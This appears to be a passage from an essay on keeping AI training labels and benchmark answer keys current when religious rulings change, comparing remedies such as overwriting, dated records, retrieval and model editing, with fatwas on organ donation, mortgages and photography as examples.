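Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions about current rulings, and 80 of the reference answers (8%) are out of date. Model A gives the current ruling 90% of the time, both on those 80 questions and on the other 920. Model B also gives the current ruling on 90% of the 920, but it gives the old ruling on all 80.

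| Model | Right on 920 fresh items | Truly right on 80 stale items | Marked right on 80 stale items | Score | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 828 | 72 | 8 | 83.6% | 90.0% |
| B | 828 | 0 | 80 | 90.8% | 82.8% |

Model A loses 72 marks for giving current verdicts and gains eight for its mistakes. It is really 7.2 points better than Model B but scores 7.2 points worse, so a tester who trusts the scores will pick the wrong model.

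When only two verdicts are possible, a stale label causes every right answer to be marked wrong and every wrong answer to be marked right. If two models do equally well on the fresh items but differ on the stale ones, even a few stale labels will therefore rank them in the wrong order. To make up for this, Model A would have to beat Model B by more than 7.8 percentage points on the fresh items.

Wrong labels don't always reverse a ranking. If both models gave the current verdict on 90% of the mislabelled items, both would lose the same number of marks and the ranking would stay fair. The order reverses here because Model B makes the same mistakes as the key. That is likely with stale labels, since the key-writer and the model may have learned from the same old books.

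A few bad labels matter most when the leading models have similar scores. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), a study of tests on the meanings of words, makes this observation about systems that score within a point of each other. It also describes a way to check whether a model has memorised a public answer key. If it has, its accuracy should fall on the items whose labels the testers correct. In the invented test, Model B's accuracy on the 80 corrected items would fall from 100% to zero, while Model A's would rise from 10% to 90%.

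Deleting the 80 items would be easier than correcting them, but both models would then score 90%, and the scores would not show that Model B is out of date.

Answer keys in medicine have also gone out of date. Huang and colleagues, who retrained a small model on current cancer guidance, had experts check an older test. Only 43.8% of its lung cancer questions still agreed with the current guideline, compared with 92.2% of its liver cancer questions. All eight updated versions of the model scored lower on the lung questions than the version without the update. *When Benchmarks Age* found that popular tests penalised up-to-date answers on about 8% to 24% of time-sensitive questions, depending on the model and the test. These figures are approximate, because about a tenth of the supposedly current answers failed a manual check.

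### Comparing the remedies

**Overwriting** replaces "forbidden" with "allowed" and discards the old label. It takes little work and serves people who ask about the present. *StaleBench* (2026), which tests how AI agents store changing facts, shows that overwriting can fail when the system doesn't recognise that two statements are versions of one fact. This is difficult to judge with rulings. "Shafi calls the prayer valid" and "Shafi tells people to avoid the loudspeaker" are both true and answer different questions, but they look like rival versions of one verdict.

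**Deleting** the label stops the developer from teaching the old verdict again but doesn't teach the model the new one, so the model may answer from the handbook in its pretraining text. Deletion makes most sense for a label that was always wrong and that nobody knows how to correct.

Instead of deleting old data, developers can give it less weight. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) multiplies the weight of each preference pair by a discount factor for every time step since the pair was collected. With a factor of 0.9 per year, a ten-year-old pair would count for about 35% as much as a new one. This suits preferences that change steadily, but age is a poor guide to whether a ruling still holds. Rashid Rida's ruling permitting toilet paper is about a century old and still holds, yet the discount would remove almost all its weight.

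**Keeping both verdicts with their dates** has the best experimental support. Yamamoto and Kawahara took 8,819 facts that had changed, wrote sentences giving the old and new versions with their periods, and paraphrased each sentence ten times. After training on this text and a form of preference training that didn't penalize correct answers, the model got 98.2% of questions right overall. It got 95.4% right when the question was about the old fact and gave its period.

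For comparison, in published results for methods that edit a model directly, ordinary edits left the old fact available for its own period only about 2% of the time, and edits that included both facts and their dates did so at most 30% of the time. The comparison is rough because the edited model was older and the procedure was different, but the gap is very large. The facts were also simpler than most fatwas, which come with conditions and reasons.

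Sometimes a model has already learned the new ruling. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) examined 8,746 changes of office-holder, such as a new prime minister or football coach. In some cases a model favored the old name although it could produce the new one. Putting a date in front of the question recovered the new name in 61% to 81% of these cases. The study had selected these cases because a date cue helped, so the figure doesn't describe outdated answers in general. The result still suggests a simple first test, which is to repeat the question with "as of October 2026". If the answer changes, the model has learned the new ruling but needs help selecting it. If the answer stays the same, the model may never have learned the ruling.

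**Retrieval from a maintained source** means that the system looks up a current record before it answers. The developer can change the next answer by updating one record, without any training. But the source can also be out of date. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) found that one outdated document overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's, even when the prompt didn't tell the model to trust the document. Each percentage comes from only about 50 questions. In a separate test, one outdated document overturned 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct medical answers.

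Ahmed and colleagues also gave models the same old document for two dates, one when it was valid and a later one when it wasn't. Dates alone made little difference, but when the prompt said when the document stopped being valid, the larger Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases. The larger Llama model did so in 47 cases when a sentence gave the end date and in all 50 when a table did. A document's period of validity ("in force from 1973 to 1986") is therefore much more useful than its issue date alone ("issued in 1973").

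**Editing the model** changes some of its internal numbers so that it answers a particular question differently. This is quick for a single fact but may damage the model's other knowledge. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) found that every method it tested declined in the long run. According to *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), two leading methods failed after 2,000 edits made one after another, though 10,000 edits made together still worked. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, report a technique that largely preserves general abilities through up to 20,000 edits, so the limit may not last.

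Few developers would need thousands of edits for religious rulings, but *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy dropped sharply by the fiftieth edit and that several methods lost earlier edits as they added new ones. Huang and colleagues also found that editing their small model cut its score on real clinicians' questions from 0.247 to below 0.1, while the best retraining raised it slightly.

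Editing a model also has less predictable effects than changing a record. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) argues that the data used for an edit can't determine how the model will behave on other complex tasks. After editing a model to say that kidney pledges are permitted in Singapore, the developer would still have to test what it says about corneas, living donors and Deobandi muftis.

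### Which remedy suits which change

When jurists withdraw a ruling because of **corrected facts**, the developer can overwrite the answer to questions about the present, but she should keep the old ruling as dated history. She also has to look for other labels that rest on the same mistake. In the prayer-mat example, the mixed-up laboratory samples might have led someone to label a carpet with the same spray "forbidden".

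When a ruling changes because of **changed circumstances**, the training data should keep both verdicts, each with its dates and the circumstances that mattered. Abu Hanifa's rule that a buyer needs to inspect only one room was right for houses with identical rooms. Overwriting it would lose a ruling that would still fit a block of identical flats.

For a **lapsed condition**, the label should store the rule, such as "a conventional mortgage is allowed if no Islamic lender serves the area", and the system should look up whether one serves the user's area. Editing the model would be a poor choice because the answer varies from city to city. The lookup could use a maintained source that draws on reviews of individual lenders by the Assembly of Muslim Jurists of America (AMJA).

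After a **new reading of the law**, the developer should keep both positions and name who holds each. If she overwrites every "forbidden" label on photography because most Sunni jurists now permit it, she wrongly treats the opposing opinion as withdrawn.

Overwriting a label does the most damage when the label names a broad framework, such as "Islam" or "the Hanafi school", because it may remove a view that qualified jurists still teach. If some jurists do still teach it, the developer should narrow the label to them instead of discarding it. Overwriting a label about one committee that has reversed itself loses only the record of its earlier ruling.

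A **shift in authority** can make a label out of date even if no jurist has changed his mind. The label for "What does the Saudi grand mufti hold on photographs?" needed a new check in October 2025, when Saleh al-Fawzan took the office, but a label about al-Fawzan's own view did not. The developer should update the record of who holds the office and leave each jurist's recorded position unchanged.

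### A label record

A record with eight fields would hold most of what these repairs require. The table fills it in for Singapore's rulings on kidney donation.

| Field | Old ruling | Its successor |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Muslims may not leave their kidneys to a patient in a will | Kidney transplants are allowed |
| Framework | Muslims who follow Singapore's Islamic council, Muis | The same |
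| Authority | Muis's Fatwa Committee | The same |
| Place | Singapore | Singapore |
| Dates | In force from 1973 to 1986 | In force since 1986 |
| Conditions | None recorded | Dire necessity, to save a life |
| Cause of change | Better surgery and more information about kidney disease; later also a new reading of God's ownership of the body | Not applicable |
| Successor | The 1986 ruling | None recorded; a 2007 ruling added presumed consent |

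A grader would use the old ruling for a question about 1980 and the new one for a question about 2026. She couldn't settle a question about March 1986, because the record gives only the year of the change. The committee may also have stated conditions that its later summary leaves out, so "None recorded" doesn't establish that there were none.

The cause of change is the least certain field in a record, because jurists don't always give their real reasons. Whoever fills it in should cite a source or write "unknown". A framework with several positions needs a record for each one, so the Hanafi school would need at least eight records on organ donation.

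Developers could generate labels from these records and store a link to the source record with each label. When a record changes, they could then find the fine-tuning examples, preference pairs and test items that depend on it, as well as the reward models trained on those pairs.

### What should trigger a review

Somebody should check a record when any of these things happens:

- The authority issues, amends or withdraws a ruling on the question.
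- A new person takes over an office that the record names.
- A fact in the conditions changes, such as whether a city has an Islamic lender.
- Someone corrects a source behind the record.
- Several strong models or qualified readers reject the same reference answer.
- Nobody has checked the record for a set period.

Scheduled checks are necessary because muftis often change their rulings without announcing it. Vladika and colleagues found 1,535 medical questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once, and the verdict had changed on 512 of them. For religious rulings, it seems reasonable to check labels about mortgages every year and labels about toilet paper every ten years.

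A trigger only shows that a label needs attention. For AI systems that remember what users tell them, *Suggested Change Is a Separate Test for Memory-Retirement Gates* (2026) separates whether a topic has changed from whether the system may delete the old claim. Of 179 pairs of remarks in which something had changed, only 72 justified deleting the older remark. Most of the others needed confirmation first. Similarly, a newspaper report of a new fatwa could mark a label as "needs confirmation" until someone has read the fatwa.

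Sometimes the whole test needs replacing. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) lists grounds for retiring one, including a high error rate and changes in language, context or social convention. It offers these as soft guidance to apply case by case. A test on photography whose only labels are "allowed" and "forbidden" would be a candidate for replacement even if every label were current, because it can't represent rulings that allow photography only under certain conditions.

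### Who decides that opinion has shifted

When a council replaces its own ruling, any careful reader of the new text can update the record. Consolidation is harder to identify because it doesn't happen in a single text. The developer shouldn't decide alone whether it has happened, and neither should a model that learned from the labels under review. Two people trained in the framework could read the sources separately, with a third to settle disagreements. For photography, at least one of them should come from a seminary that still forbids it, because a professor in Cairo may know the Deobandi books well and still underestimate how many muftis follow them.

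These reviewers would have less power if the records listed every position with its holders. They would only have to establish who holds each position, which is easier to check than whether one side has won. The developer would still have to choose which position to mention first when a user asks about "Islam" without naming a school. She should publish that choice and her reasons, so that scholars can object.

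### Moving too early or too late

If a developer changes a label too early, the model's answers include a permission or ban that isn't yet part of the framework. A Singaporean who heard in 1985 that she could pledge her kidneys might have acted against her council's ruling. If the developer changes the label too late, the model's answers still follow a lapsed ruling, and a willing donor may never sign a pledge form.

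Let p be the probability that the framework really has changed, E the harm from reporting a change that hasn't happened, and L the harm from repeating a lapsed verdict. Changing the label is better if pL is greater than (1 − p)E, or equivalently if p is greater than E/(E + L). If a false report of change is three times as harmful as repeating a lapsed verdict, she should be more than 75% sure before changing the label.

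The harm from a mistake depends on the subject and on the direction of the change. A family that takes out a mortgage because of a mistaken permission may owe interest for 25 years, while a family that waits pays rent for a few more months. A patient can die because of a mistaken ban on organ donation, but a mistaken permission can lead a believer to donate an organ against her council's ruling, which surgeons can't undo. Believers and outsiders would weigh these harms differently, so a developer should ask people who follow the framework before setting the threshold.

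She doesn't always have to choose between the two verdicts. While the evidence is incomplete, the model can answer, "The council forbade this in its last published ruling, but a newspaper reported a change this month that the council hasn't confirmed." This leaves the user less certain but tells them whom to ask. The answer works only for a while, so the record needs a deadline for contacting the council.
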